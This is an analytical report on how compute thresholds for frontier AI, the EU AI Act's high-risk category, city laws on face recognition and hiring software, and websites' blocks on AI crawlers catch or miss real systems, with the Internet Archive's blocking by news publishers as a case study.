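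To find models above 10^25, Epoch reviewed the releases of companies with enough hardware for a training run that large. It also searched benchmark rankings for models that scored as well as those known to be above the threshold, and checked the most popular large models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. It found 33 models from 12 developers, including 19 from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Epoch regards nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision and ten as speculative. Another 22 models are probably below the threshold, but Epoch could not rule out that they exceed it.

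Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) makes projections up to 2030. The researchers first project each year's largest training run from what companies invest in the biggest computing cluster, how much computing a dollar buys, and how long a run lasts. They then assume that other models will be distributed below the largest one much as they were between 2010 and 2024, with an adjustment for how many are near the top. Finally, they project the total number of notable models, draw that many from the distribution, and count those above each threshold. They run the calculation for three scenarios.

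| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest computing cluster in 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 | about 10 | about 30 | about 80 |
| Notable models above 10^26 by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

The scenarios partly reflect judgment. Epoch polled 13 of its staff on two of the inputs, and it lowered the investment figures after finding that the first versions implied unreasonable electricity demand in 2030.

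The first of these dates is now a month away, but Epoch's list does not show which scenario was closest, because in late November 2026 it still had no model released after mid-2025. Only two models on the list, xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, have estimates above 10^26, and Epoch thinks Claude Opus 4 could have used as little as 5 × 10^25. Maldonado repeats the forecast in 2026 without giving a newer count.

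Epoch's count is also lower than the number of models a regulator would have to deal with. It includes only "notable" models, meaning ones that are highly cited, widely used, expensive to train, state of the art or historically important. This leaves out many models at thresholds well below the frontier, and only 156 of the 324 models above 10^23 met the test. Epoch also combines a model and its later versions into one entry, such as DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek made by training V3 further.

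American law may treat such versions differently. The FRONTIER Act's compute total includes the original training run and any fine-tuning that the developer "applies to a preceding foundation model". On one reading, a university group that spends a few thousand dollars adapting a published model must count all the compute used to train the original, and so becomes a frontier developer itself. The drafters probably didn't intend this, but a cautious group might decide not to adapt the model.

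### Models on the wrong side of the line

A fixed compute threshold gradually covers models that are far from the frontier. In Epoch's median scenario, the compute of the largest training run grows 4.6-fold a year, mostly because companies spend more, but also because hardware gets cheaper and runs get longer. At that rate, a threshold set at the frontier is about a hundred times below it after three years. No model on the market had reached 10^26 operations when the Biden administration chose that threshold. Epoch expects 235 notable models to have passed it by 2030, but only about 11 of the notable models published that year to use more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run.

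Meanwhile, capable models can stay below the threshold. Maldonado lists several ways to make a smaller model that keeps much of a larger one's ability, including distillation and pruning, which removes the less important parts of a network. Developers also keep learning how to get more from the same amount of training. DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on several tests of mathematics and programming. DeepSeek's published figures for V3, R1's base model, imply about 3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU's upper threshold, while Epoch thinks o1 is above 10^25. If so, the EU's presumption would have covered o1 but not R1, although the Commission can also designate a model that is below the threshold.

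Reasoning models such as these get some of their ability by doing more computing each time they answer a question. The American laws count the computing used in the reinforcement learning that teaches a model to reason, which partly meets Ball's objection that older thresholds overlooked this training. They don't count the computing done at run time. Arnold and Bernardo accept that a threshold based on training alone could miss models that depend heavily on run-time computing, but reply that for any given amount of run-time computing, the model with more training compute still tends to do better.

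Specialised biological models are a third group below the threshold. Epoch looked for biology models above 10^25 and found none, so a threshold of 10^26 would not cover any that it knew of. The FRONTIER Act would exclude them even if they were larger, because it applies only to foundation models, which must have broad training data and general outputs. Yet the Act is meant to prevent harms that include a model helping with a biological weapon. The 2023 order suited that risk better because it set a lower threshold for biological models.

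Lenhart is also concerned that a threshold may encourage developers to keep a model just under it instead of making the model safer. She argues that many systemic risks, such as misinformation and privacy violations, occur in general-purpose models of every size.

### Capability tests or scheduled updates

Maldonado wants Congress to replace the fixed compute threshold with a definition based on the capabilities that make a model dangerous. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, would write the definition in consultation with companies and revise it regularly. She points to the EU's AI Act, which defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models and lets the Commission amend its thresholds as algorithms and hardware improve.

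Arnold and Bernardo agree that any threshold will become obsolete, and that capabilities are closer to risk than compute is. But capabilities are harder to define and measure, so they would keep compute as a first filter and apply capability tests to the models that pass it. They mainly want laws to include an updating clause. They note that the final version of SB 1047, an earlier California bill, had none apart from an adjustment for inflation. Legislators tend to fear that such clauses will allow sudden changes, let agencies extend their own reach, or rely on agencies that lack the expertise. Arnold and Bernardo suggest reviews on a fixed schedule, a named and properly funded updater, and a purpose clause, which could, for instance, tell the regulator to leave out models that it confidently believes pose little or no material risk.

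The two positions are closer than they first seem, since both support regular revision and capability tests. They differ on what first determines whether a developer is covered. If a capability test does, someone has to test every plausible model to learn which ones the law applies to, and developers find out late. A compute threshold is easier to apply, but R1 or a small biological model would fall below it and never reach the capability tests. A drafter could let officials designate models below the threshold, as the EU does. The law would then miss fewer models, but officials would have the kind of discretion that makes legislators nervous.

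The federal government has already tried defining models by capability. An executive order of June 2026 uses classified benchmarks to identify "covered frontier models", according to ML Strategies, a Washington consultancy. The administration reportedly finished a voluntary testing framework for these models in August but declined to publish it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* says the models match or exceed today's most advanced, and argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. Classified tests may track danger better than a FLOP count, but the definition is neither transparent nor accessible, in Diver's terms, and outsiders can't count the models it covers.

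### Who may move the line

A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal sets a compute threshold of 10^26 and lets the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition, but Biometric Update reports that any change would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act defines frontier models by capability, with no fixed compute threshold, according to the law firm King & Spalding. It would give the government access to these models but would not require its approval before release. California legislators removed the Attorney General's power to adjust SB 53's definitions by regulation, and the law now requires only an annual reassessment.

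The July text of the FRONTIER Act goes further than most in describing a good threshold. It requires a Commerce Department official to set each threshold so that it covers the models and developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and leaves out the rest. The official must account for advances in algorithms and hardware, and review the thresholds at least every two years. But the bill allows only increases, so the official can raise a threshold that covers too many harmless models but can't lower it without a new law, even if developers learn to build dangerous models with 10^25 operations.

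This one-way power makes political sense because it protects smaller developers from an agency that wants to expand. It also means that each review can only shrink the covered class, possibly reducing recall. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praises the bill for keeping today's technical safety standards out of the statute because they will soon be out of date. The 10^26 threshold, which is in the statute, could also soon be out of date.

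Trahan has since proposed a revised version. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes it as one of three serious frontier bills under consideration in early December. The other two are Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan House draft. Their duties are much heavier than those of the state laws, which mostly concern transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. Under MONITOR, a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model, and under SAFE, government evaluators would work inside the companies. If a reporting law covers a harmless model, its developer has to do some paperwork, whereas a licensing law would delay the model's release. So a threshold that was tolerable for reporting may be too low for licensing.

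### What the counts say about risk

Maldonado treats the forecast of more than 200 models as a sign that the 10^26 line is failing, because it was meant to cover only a handful. That follows if danger depends on being near the frontier. Suppose that 15 models above the line are dangerous in both 2027 and 2030. If the line covers 30 models in 2027 and 235 in 2030, its precision falls from 50% to about 6%. But if danger depends on an absolute level of ability, such as the ability to guide a novice through making a pathogen, an old model does not become harmless when a larger one appears. There may then be many more dangerous models in 2030, and raising the line would exempt them.

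The FRONTIER Act defines catastrophic risk in absolute terms, as a material contribution to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The EU uses a relative standard, comparing models with the most advanced ones. The same count of covered models could therefore justify raising the threshold under one law and keeping it under the other.

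A count is still useful for practical questions, such as how many safety reports an agency will have to read and how quickly that number will grow. It is like counting the 25 things the park rule caught before checking which of them are noisy. It leaves out models below the threshold, and Epoch's list cannot include a model that a company has trained but never disclosed, which might be the most capable of all.

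## Tests that sort real systems under legal categories

Anyone with a list of models can check a compute threshold, but most legal categories have no number in them. To find out what such a category covers, a researcher has to apply the legal definition to real systems and record each one as covered, not covered or undecided. The undecided cases show where the wording is unclear. Like a count of models above a threshold, the result gives only the size of the covered class.

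The EU's AI Act suits this kind of test because most of its duties depend on one classification. The Act bans a short list of practices and classifies some other systems as "high-risk." A system can be high-risk because it is a product that needs an outside safety assessment, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one. It can also be high-risk because its use appears in the Act's Annex III, which covers areas such as employment, education, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Some other systems, including chatbots, mainly have to disclose that they are AI, and the rest are largely unregulated. A study for the European Commission estimated that a company with 50 employees would spend between €216,000 and €319,000 in the first year to comply for one high-risk product.

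### The 2023 test of 106 business systems

The best-known test is *AI Act* (2023), published by appliedAI, a Munich organisation that promotes the use of AI in business, and the Bavarian digital ministry. appliedAI's staff took 106 systems from a public library of examples, covering ten business functions from purchasing to legal work. For each system, they asked whether it met the draft Act's definition of an AI system, whether it fell within the Act's scope, whether it was prohibited, and whether it was high-risk.

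They found 19 high-risk systems (18%), 44 low-risk ones (42%) and 42 that they could not place (40%). One system might have been prohibited. The high-risk share could therefore be anywhere from 18% to 58%, depending on how regulators and courts settle the unclear cases. Results varied by function, with nine of the ten human resources systems classed as high-risk, 13 of the 14 marketing systems as low-risk and seven of the ten accounting systems as unclear.

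Much of the uncertainty came from a few terms. The employment category covered systems that allocate tasks to workers, but the draft did not define a "task", so it was hard to say whether software that suggests a route to a truck driver allocates one. It was hard to say whether a bank that screens for money laundering because the law requires it is acting "on behalf of" the police. The term "safety component" was also unclear. appliedAI gives the example of a smartphone app that predicts when an elevator needs maintenance. The app is not part of the elevator, but somebody could get hurt if it misses a fault.

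Other cases were unclear only because the library's descriptions were short, and appliedAI says that more detail might have reduced the 40%. Better drafting of the law would not help with those cases, and the published breakdown does not separate them from the ones where the law's wording was at fault. The sample also left out medicine, aviation, education and public administration, where one would expect many high-risk systems. Because appliedAI wants companies to adopt AI, it has some reason to stress uncertainty, but it also reported that most of the unclear cases looked as if they could be low-risk in its discussions with European institutions, which weakens its own warning. It still expected companies in doubt to choose the high-risk label, which would be over-compliance.

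### Why the estimates differ

The Commission had expected a smaller category, estimating in its 2021 impact assessment that 5% to 15% of AI applications would be high-risk. In *Request to review the Impact Assessment of the AI Act*, Voss (2022), a German member of the European Parliament, contrasted this estimate, which he gave as 10%, with the draft's "expansive definition". He wanted Parliament's own staff to prepare a substitute assessment.

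In *Quantitative study about the estimated impact of the AI Act*, Hauer, Krafft and colleagues (2023) classified German AI products and projects listed on the platform Lernende Systeme. Experts in computer science and law applied the first draft of the Act, from April 2021, and concluded that it would regulate about 30% of the systems and leave the rest as low-risk. They add that the list is not representative and that they often could not tell whether a provision applied. The 30% may include systems that only have to disclose that they are AI, so it is not necessarily the share that is high-risk.

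The largest recent test is *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, published in 2026 by the appliedAI Institute for Europe, appliedAI's non-profit subsidiary. It covers 628 German startups. The institute used a language model with web search to collect descriptions of 2,451 uses of AI from the startups' websites. Five other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google and Mistral, then classified each use under the final Act, and the institute used the majority label. Two human reviewers checked the labels and overrode those they thought wrong. The institute gave each startup the label of its riskiest product. It could not classify 69 startups. Of the other 559, 142 (25.4%) were high-risk.

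| | What was sorted | Legal text | Who sorted | High-risk | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission | all AI applications (an estimate) | its own 2021 draft | nobody | 5–15% | not given |
| Hauer and colleagues | German products and projects | 2021 draft | experts in computing and law | about 30% "regulated" | not given |
| appliedAI | 106 business systems | drafts of 2021 and 2022 | its staff | 18% | 40% |
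| appliedAI Institute for Europe | 628 startups | final Act | five language models, then two people | 23% | 11% |

The last row's high-risk share is lower than 25.4% because its total includes the undecided startups. If all 69 were high-risk, the share would be 34%.

The appliedAI Institute for Europe concludes that the Commission's estimate does not hold for German AI startups. But the Commission estimated the share of applications that are high-risk, while the institute reports the share of companies with at least one high-risk product. If each of the 142 high-risk startups had exactly one such product, only about 6% of the 2,451 uses would be high-risk, near the bottom of the Commission's range. If all of their products were high-risk, the share would probably be closer to a quarter. The company figure is still more useful to a founder, because a single high-risk product is enough to bring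 in the heavier duties.

The institute also ignored the Act's exceptions for minor uses within the listed areas, which raises the high-risk share. When the models' votes tied, it chose the lower risk level, which can lower that share. It sampled only startups that have AI at their core or use it significantly, so the results are weak evidence about large manufacturers or public agencies.

Anyone who wants to repeat the exercise can use the appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risk Classification Database* (2024), which holds 641 classified systems and records who classified each batch. The first batch is the 106 systems from 2023.

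### How well the raters agree

A sorting test is only as reliable as its raters, and this is easier to examine when the raters are language models. In the startup study, the five models together called 197 startups high-risk. The reviewers agreed on 142 of these and lowered the other 55, out of 58 labels they changed in all. Measured against the reviewers' reading of the law, the models had 72% precision and 100% recall. These figures don't measure whether the law covers the right systems.

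The perfect recall is less impressive than it looks because the reviewers started from the models' labels. If the models wrongly called a startup low-risk, the mistake would count only if a reviewer noticed it. *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (2026) reports that an automated classifier tested on written scenarios had 82% precision and 88% recall for the high-risk class. The two lowest classes were harder to tell apart because the Act does not clearly define them.

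Human raters can disagree even when they read the same file. In *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation*, Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues (2026) asked five specialists in AI ethics, none of them a lawyer, to classify two open-source systems. One program ranks job applicants, and all five experts called it high-risk. The other outlines organs in medical scans and predicts facts about the patient's body. Three experts called it high-risk, one called it prohibited, and one could not tell.

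Two systems are too few to estimate how often experts disagree, and the researchers chose the imaging program partly because its classification is debatable. The experts also saw the label that the researchers' software had proposed, which was high-risk for both systems. Seeing it should have made them more likely to agree, so their split over the imaging program is more striking.

A proper test would use many systems and report a statistic such as Cohen's or Fleiss's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

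kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If two raters each call a quarter of all systems high-risk and agree on 80% of them, kappa is only about 0.47, because two people guessing at those rates would agree on 62.5%. In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026), four raters sorted 87 of the Act's requirements by type and reached a kappa of 0.69, which researchers usually call substantial agreement. They agreed most about plain documentation duties. Deciding whether a real product belongs in a category is a different and often harder task, since the rater needs facts about the product as well as the text.

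Companies usually have to classify their own systems. For *Self-Service or Not?*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026) built a web tool that leads users through the Act's questions, and 78 employees of one global company tried it on systems they worked with. The 11 users whom the researchers watched struggled with the terms "AI system" and "safety component", and when the tool asked about prohibited practices, several based their answers on how someone might misuse their product instead of on its intended use. Only half of those who answered a follow-up survey felt confident about classifying a system alone with the tool. Of the 67 who worked unobserved, 21 reported difficulty with particular questions. Nine mentioned the question of whether a product needs an outside assessment, which can depend on any of 20 other EU laws.

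### How the EU narrowed its definitions

The Commission's first draft defined an AI system as software that used any technique on a list and produced outputs such as predictions or recommendations for goals that people had set. The list included machine learning, logic-based methods, "statistical approaches" and "search and optimization methods". Glauner (2022) pointed out in *An Assessment of the AI Regulation Proposed by the European Commission* that a program that computes an average uses a statistical method, so the draft would treat it as AI.

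In late 2022 the Council, which represents the member states, proposed dropping the statistical methods. The final Act replaced the list with the inference test. Ebers (2024), in *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, which a technology industry association funded, argues that this test still covers almost all software. The Act sets no minimum level of autonomy, and a system "may" adapt after release but does not have to. Ebers also objects that lawmakers wrote many of the high-risk duties, such as those on training data, for machine learning, so they make little sense for a program that follows fixed logic. American bills can have the reverse problem. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* describes a New Mexico bill that covers systems generating any kind of content but requires developers to disclose the "factors in the data" behind an output.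 A developer could do that for a credit-scoring model but hardly for a chatbot.

The Commission's guidelines of February 2025 answered some of this criticism. Besides the standard regression methods, they exclude very simple predictors, such as a program that always forecasts a share price as its historical average, which is close to Glauner's example. But they exclude some systems for their "limited capacity" to analyse patterns and adjust their output, and Schnitzer and colleagues note that the guidelines do not define this. The new wording fits the purpose better but is harder to apply, which is the kind of trade-off Diver described.

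Lawmakers also narrowed the high-risk category. In the 2021 draft, a system with a listed use was high-risk, however trivial its part in the work. The final Act exempts a system if the provider can show that it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. Ebers mentions tools that find duplicate records or polish the wording of a text. These can qualify for the exemption, but the provider has to justify and document it. The paper also identifies gaps in the Act's coverage. The Act does not cover military systems, leaves self-driving cars and aircraft mostly to other laws, and sets few requirements for a care robot that talks to elderly people unless the robot counts as a medical device.

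The latest changes are in an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before many of the high-risk duties were due to apply. It postpones the duties for listed uses to December 2027 and those for regulated products to August 2028. It also addresses the "safety component" problem. According to its recitals on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, the term should include only AI that could harm the health and safety of people or property. A Mondaq commentary on the provisional deal says that functions that merely assist users or optimise performance will not automatically be high-risk.

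This should help the maker of software that tunes a building's heating. It does less for the elevator app, because a missed fault could still injure someone. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the same regulation widened the Act elsewhere by banning systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, which the original list of prohibitions did not name.

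In May 2026 the Commission published draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk, and the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) reports that it invited comments until 23 June. Another firm, Gowling WLG, says the drafts rely heavily on a system's "intended purpose", which the provider must describe consistently in all its materials, and that the listed uses will cover more ordinary business software than many firms expect. Intended purpose is a sensible test for a tool with a single use, but the appliedAI Institute for Europe found that many startups sell one system to several industries, and the same system can be high-risk for one customer and low-risk for another. The institute's study predates the draft guidelines and the amendments, so its 25.4% figure describes an older version of the rule, although the institute does not expect the amendments to change the figure much.

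### San Francisco's phones

A much shorter law can cause the same problem with ordinary products. In May 2019 San Francisco forbade its city departments to obtain, retain, access or use face-recognition technology. Supporters were worried about surveillance, especially by the police. When city staff began to list the technology they already had, they found that many of them were carrying devices with face recognition. *Wired* reported that December that the ban had made city-issued iPhones with Face ID, which unlocks a phone by recognising its owner's face, illegal even if the feature was switched off.

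The city's supervisors amended the law the same month. Departments may now obtain a product that includes face recognition if its other features are critically necessary and there is no viable alternative, but employees still may not use the face recognition. The amendment therefore allows the phones but still wrongly bans face unlock. City workers have to type a passcode, although unlocking a phone with its owner's face does not monitor anyone else. A trial inventory before the vote would probably have revealed the problem, because the staff found it as soon as they started counting.

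### New York's missing audits

New York City's law on hiring software has the opposite weakness. Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires employers that use an "automated employment decision tool" to commission a yearly audit for race and sex bias, publish a summary and notify applicants. The law covers software that produces a score, classification or recommendation used to "substantially assist or replace" human judgment. The city's rules define that phrase narrowly, so employers are covered only if they rely on the software's output alone, give it more weight than any other criterion, or use it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors. An employer whose recruiters consider the score alongside an interview and a résumé can decide that the law does not apply.

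For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students check 391 employers for the documents the law requires. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The researchers do not conclude that the other employers broke the law, because an employer's website looks the same whether it uses no such tool, uses one in a way the rules do not cover, or is ignoring the law. The compliance rate for audit reports would be 100% if only those 18 employers used covered tools, but 9% if 200 did.

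This seems to contradict appliedAI's expectation that companies in doubt will choose the stricter label. The penalties may explain part of the difference. Lewis Silkin gives the maximum fine for breaking the EU's high-risk rules as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, while a first violation in New York costs at most $500. A New York employer that publishes an audit may also give evidence to applicants who want to sue for discrimination. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8, a common rule of thumb for acceptable differences between groups, so employers with worse results may have preferred to conclude that the law did not cover them.

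The EU also lets providers judge for themselves whether a listed use is minor enough to escape the high-risk category, but they must document the assessment so that inspectors can check it. In New York City, an employer that decides it is not covered does not have to publish anything. City officials reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance. In a December 2025 audit of the law's enforcement, the New York State Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same 32 companies and found at least 17 potential violations.

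## Measurements of web archives and research crawlers caught by AI blocks

On the web, software decides whether to block a crawler each time it requests a page. Anyone can record the decision by sending a request or reading the site's robots.txt, and researchers have done this for millions of websites. Coverage is harder to measure under the EU's AI Act or New York's hiring law, because people decide which systems those rules cover and often disagree.

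Websites have understandable reasons to refuse AI crawlers. A search engine sends readers to the pages it copies, while a chatbot often answers the question itself. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) cites mid-2025 figures from Cloudflare, which carries more than 16% of internet traffic. Google's search crawler read about 14 pages for every visitor Google sent back, OpenAI's crawler about 1,700 and Anthropic's about 73,000. A site therefore pays to serve AI crawlers and gets few readers in return. But crawlers run by archives and universities also send few readers, and Longpre points out in *AI crawler wars threaten to make the web more closed for everyone* that security monitoring, accessibility tools and investigative research rely on crawlers too.

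### How a site turns a crawler away

A program that requests a web page sends a name with the request. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) lists 24 names connected with AI and sorts most of them by purpose. OpenAI, for example, uses GPTBot to collect training data, OAI-SearchBot to build a search index, and ChatGPT-User to fetch pages needed to answer a user's question. The program's operator chooses the name, so a dishonest operator can send the name of an ordinary browser.

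A site's mildest response is a request in its robots.txt file, a convention from 1994. Each group of lines names a crawler and lists the parts of the site it may or may not visit. An asterisk stands for every crawler the file does not name. For example, a site could allow Googlebot everywhere, disallow GPTBot entirely and ask all other crawlers to stay out of one folder.

New crawlers appear constantly, so many site owners rely on lists of names that somebody else maintains. Dark Visitors keeps one and can update a customer's robots.txt automatically, and Cloudflare keeps another. These lists can include archives' crawlers as well as those of AI companies. Common Crawl, for example, has copied a large sample of the web since 2008 and gives the copies away. Researchers in many fields use them, and so do AI developers. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2026)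 includes Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, among the 63 AI names it studies, but notes that no AI company operates it. A site owner who blocks every name on a list that includes CCBot keeps the site's pages from researchers as well as AI developers who use Common Crawl.

A site can also refuse the request itself. The server checks the visitor's name, its internet address or whether it is running a real browser, and answers unwanted visitors with an error, a puzzle meant for humans or a fake page. Many sites leave this to a hosting or security firm. Cloudflare began to block AI crawlers by default in July 2025. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026) found that Cloudflare and its competitor Akamai stand in front of 49% of the sites it tested but account for 75% of the refusals of AI crawlers.

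Among sites behind Akamai, 32% refused a bot with an unfamiliar name and 45% refused ChatGPT-User. Among sites behind Cloudflare, 0.9% refused the unfamiliar bot and 27% refused ChatGPT-User. The Akamai figures suggest a general filter against bots, while the Cloudflare figures suggest a rule written for particular AI names. A small, unknown university crawler would be refused much less often on Cloudflare's sites, but so would an AI scraper that used a new name.

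The researchers only imitated the crawlers, which probably inflates some of these figures, because careful sites check whether a visitor's IP address matches the crawler it claims to be. In one comparison, 18% of sites refused the study's imitation Googlebot, though most of them would presumably have admitted the real one.

Many sites don't distinguish between kinds of AI crawler. Of the 1,522 sites that refused at least one of the eight AI names in the study, 726 refused all eight and 350 refused only the ones that collect training data.

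| Method | What it relies on | How it catches an archive | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| robots.txt rule for all crawlers | the crawler's cooperation | the archive obeys a rule meant for every robot | any crawler that ignores the file |
| robots.txt rule for named crawlers | cooperation and a list of names | the archive's name is on the list | crawlers that ignore the file or are not on the list |
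| Refusal by name | the name sent with the request | the archive's name is on the list | scrapers that send a new or false name |
| General bot filter | the visitor's address and behaviour | the archive's crawler behaves like a robot | scrapers that imitate a human visitor well |

### News sites and the Internet Archive

The Internet Archive, an American nonprofit library, has saved copies of web pages since 1996 and lets anyone view them through its Wayback Machine. In January 2026 Nieman Lab, a Harvard publication about journalism, reported that news publishers had begun to block it because they feared that AI companies would collect their articles from the Archive's copies. The reporters searched the robots.txt files of 1,167 news sites, from a database kept by the journalist Ben Welsh, for four crawler names that Dark Visitors linked to the Archive. They found 241 sites that disallowed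 at least one. About 80% of these belonged to USA Today Co., the largest newspaper publisher in the United States, so the number largely reflects one company's decision.

In a May follow-up, *More than 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive's access*, Deck and Tameez (2026) count 382 sites in ten countries, 342 of them local. Their list includes papers from five of the seven largest local news publishers in the US. Nieman Lab appears not to have published a newer count.

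That is a rise of 59% in four months, but part of it comes from a wider search. In May the reporters added three crawler names that they had confirmed belonged to the Archive, and they also checked sites outside Welsh's database. Dividing 382 by 1,167 therefore does not give the share of news sites that block the Archive.

The crawler names are also unreliable. Mark Graham, who directs the Wayback Machine, told Nieman Lab that it does not use the names ia_archiver, ia_archiverbot or ia_archiver-web.archive.org. The Intercept (2023) traces some of the confusion to Alexa Internet, a separate company that gave the Archive more than three petabytes of crawled pages between 1996 and 2020. Nieman Lab still counts one of the three names because publishers who disallow it believe they are blocking the Archive. WIRED's *The Internet's Most Powerful Archiving Tool Is in Peril* (2026) reports that the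 company Originality AI found 23 major news sites disallowing ia_archiverbot. If Graham is right, a site that disallows only that name has not blocked the Archive.

A robots.txt file that correctly names the Archive's crawler may still not show whether the crawler is blocked. In 2017 the Archive announced that it would no longer always follow these files, but heise online's *Fighting AI training* found that the Archive seems to respect the recent blocks at El País and Le Monde. The New York Times has gone further since late 2025, using what Graham calls a "hard block". The Guardian lets the crawler in but excludes its articles from the Archive's API, which other software can use to query the collection, and filters them out of the Wayback Machine's public pages. A count based on robots.txt files would miss a site that took only the Guardian's approach.

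#### The publishers' case

Publishers see the Archive as a way around their AI restrictions. A newspaper can refuse GPTBot, sue OpenAI and sell licences to other AI companies, but these measures are worth less if anyone can get the same articles from a free, well-organised collection. MediaPost's *Not In Our Back Yard* quotes the Times's explanation from January that the Wayback Machine gives "unfettered access" to its content, including to AI companies, without authorisation. By April the paper was making a stronger claim, with a spokesperson saying in TechRadar's *AI could mean the end of the Wayback Machine* that AI companies are using Times content on the Archive "in violation of copyright law to directly compete with us".

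Other publishers give somewhat different reasons. Robert Hahn, the Guardian's head of business affairs, worries mainly about the Internet Archive's API, because AI companies look for structured databases. He considers the Wayback Machine itself "less risky", according to Pixel Envy's *Publishers Are Restricting Internet Archive, Access Attempting to Avoid A.I. Scraping*. The Financial Times blocks every bot that tries to copy its paywalled articles, including the Archive's. The Atlantic's chief executive, Nicholas Thompson, calls the Wayback Machine an amazing resource but expects its contents to reach the large AI companies and many small ones. The Baltimore Banner worries that chatbots will cite its stories improperly, according to Hackaday's *News Sites Are Blocking Internet Archive Over AI Scraping Fears* (2026).

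Some evidence suggests that AI companies use the Internet Archive to get content from sites that block them. The Next Web's *News publishers are blocking the Internet Archive’s Wayback Machine* mentions a 2023 Washington Post analysis that found data from the Archive in major AI training sets. The programmer Simon Willison quotes a 2025 report in The Verge that Reddit blocked the Wayback Machine because AI companies had been caught scraping Reddit posts from it.

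Publishers also have a financial motive, since they can now sell their old articles. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, list newspapers, including the Wall Street Journal and the Washington Post, that allow OpenAI's crawlers but disallow those of other AI companies, a pattern they attribute to licensing agreements. A publisher that sells its articles this way has a reason to block the Archive even if no AI company has yet taken articles from it, because a buyer will pay less for something it could get free.

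#### The Archive's reply

Nieman Lab reports that no news publisher has confirmed to it that an AI company took its articles from the Wayback Machine. Deck has said that many publishers acted in advance, out of fear. Fight for the Future's *20,000+ Call on The Atlantic, New York Times, and USA Today* (2026) calls the publishers' reason "purely theoretical". That goes too far, because Reddit, though not a news publisher, says it has caught companies taking its content this way. The Times also says this is happening, although its published statement names no company and gives no example. Publishers cannot see the Archive's server records, so they would have trouble proving a case even if there were many.

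The Internet Archive says it limits how fast visitors can request pages, filters traffic and watches for new scraping patterns. Its terms allow people to use the collections only for scholarship and research, and it works with Cloudflare to monitor bots. The Next Web reports that the Archive also prevents bulk downloads of some sites' material. Outsiders cannot easily check how well these measures work, and a scraper that works slowly and spreads its requests over many addresses might still collect a lot of material.

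Graham's better argument is about where to block AI companies. They would take articles from the Archive, which can control access to its copies, whereas a publisher that blocks the Archive's crawler stops it from making a copy for anyone, including courts and historians. The Guardian's exclusion from the API fits Hahn's worry closely because it limits the bulk access he fears. Its filter on article pages fits much less well because it also keeps out readers looking up a single story. A hard block on the crawler is the broadest of these measures, though it doesn't by itself remove the copies the Archive already holds.

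#### What the blocks cost

*The Ephemeral Web and the Case for Proactive Archiving* (2026) describes how journalists use the Wayback Machine to recover deleted pages, compare versions of a website and verify what was public earlier. Wikipedia links to more than 2.6 million news articles preserved by the Wayback Machine. B.J. Mendelson, who edits a newsletter in a part of New York State with few newspapers, relies on archived stories from outlets that have closed. Publishers depend on the Wayback Machine too. WIRED pointed out that USA Today, which was blocking the Wayback Machine, had used it extensively for a report on the US immigration agency. Graham says a senior researcher at the Times thanked him because the Wayback Machine holds material that the paper cannot find in its own archives.

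A 2024 study by the Pew Research Center found that 38% of web pages from 2013 were no longer accessible a decade later, and that roughly a quarter of the pages it sampled across the decade had disappeared. Sawood Alam, a data scientist at the Internet Archive, calculated that the Wayback Machine holds about 15% of the vanished pages, which would otherwise be lost. That means about 4 in every 100 sampled pages had gone from the live web but survived in the Wayback Machine, and about 21 were in neither. The estimate covers pages of every kind, so it doesn't show how many news stories will be lost because of the blocks. If the Archive copies news sites more thoroughly than the average page, blocking it there would lose more than the 15% figure suggests.

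Most of this loss has not happened yet. A story that the Archive failed to copy in 2026 is still on the newspaper's site, and the missing copy will matter only if the newspaper changes the story, deletes it or closes.

### Refusals in research crawls

*Web Crawl Refusals* (Ansar, Sperotto and Holz, 2025) studies how websites respond to a research crawler that obeys robots.txt. The researchers used Common Crawl's snapshot from November and December 2023, keeping only sites whose robots.txt did not disallow its crawler, CCBot. They then examined the responses that lacked the normal success code. Many were ordinary errors, such as missing pages, so the researchers wrote 147 text patterns to identify explicit refusals, such as a notice that the visitor has triggered a security service. They found refusals on about 800,000 sites, or 1.68% of all sites in the snapshot.

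Nearly two-thirds of the refusing sites, more than half a million, refuse CCBot because of one company's rule. The firewall program ModSecurity was responsible on 70% of the refusing sites, and 92% of those sites were with one hosting group, Newfold Digital, which blocks CCBot by name. The owners of these sites had not asked CCBot to stay away, and many of them probably don't know that their host refuses it.

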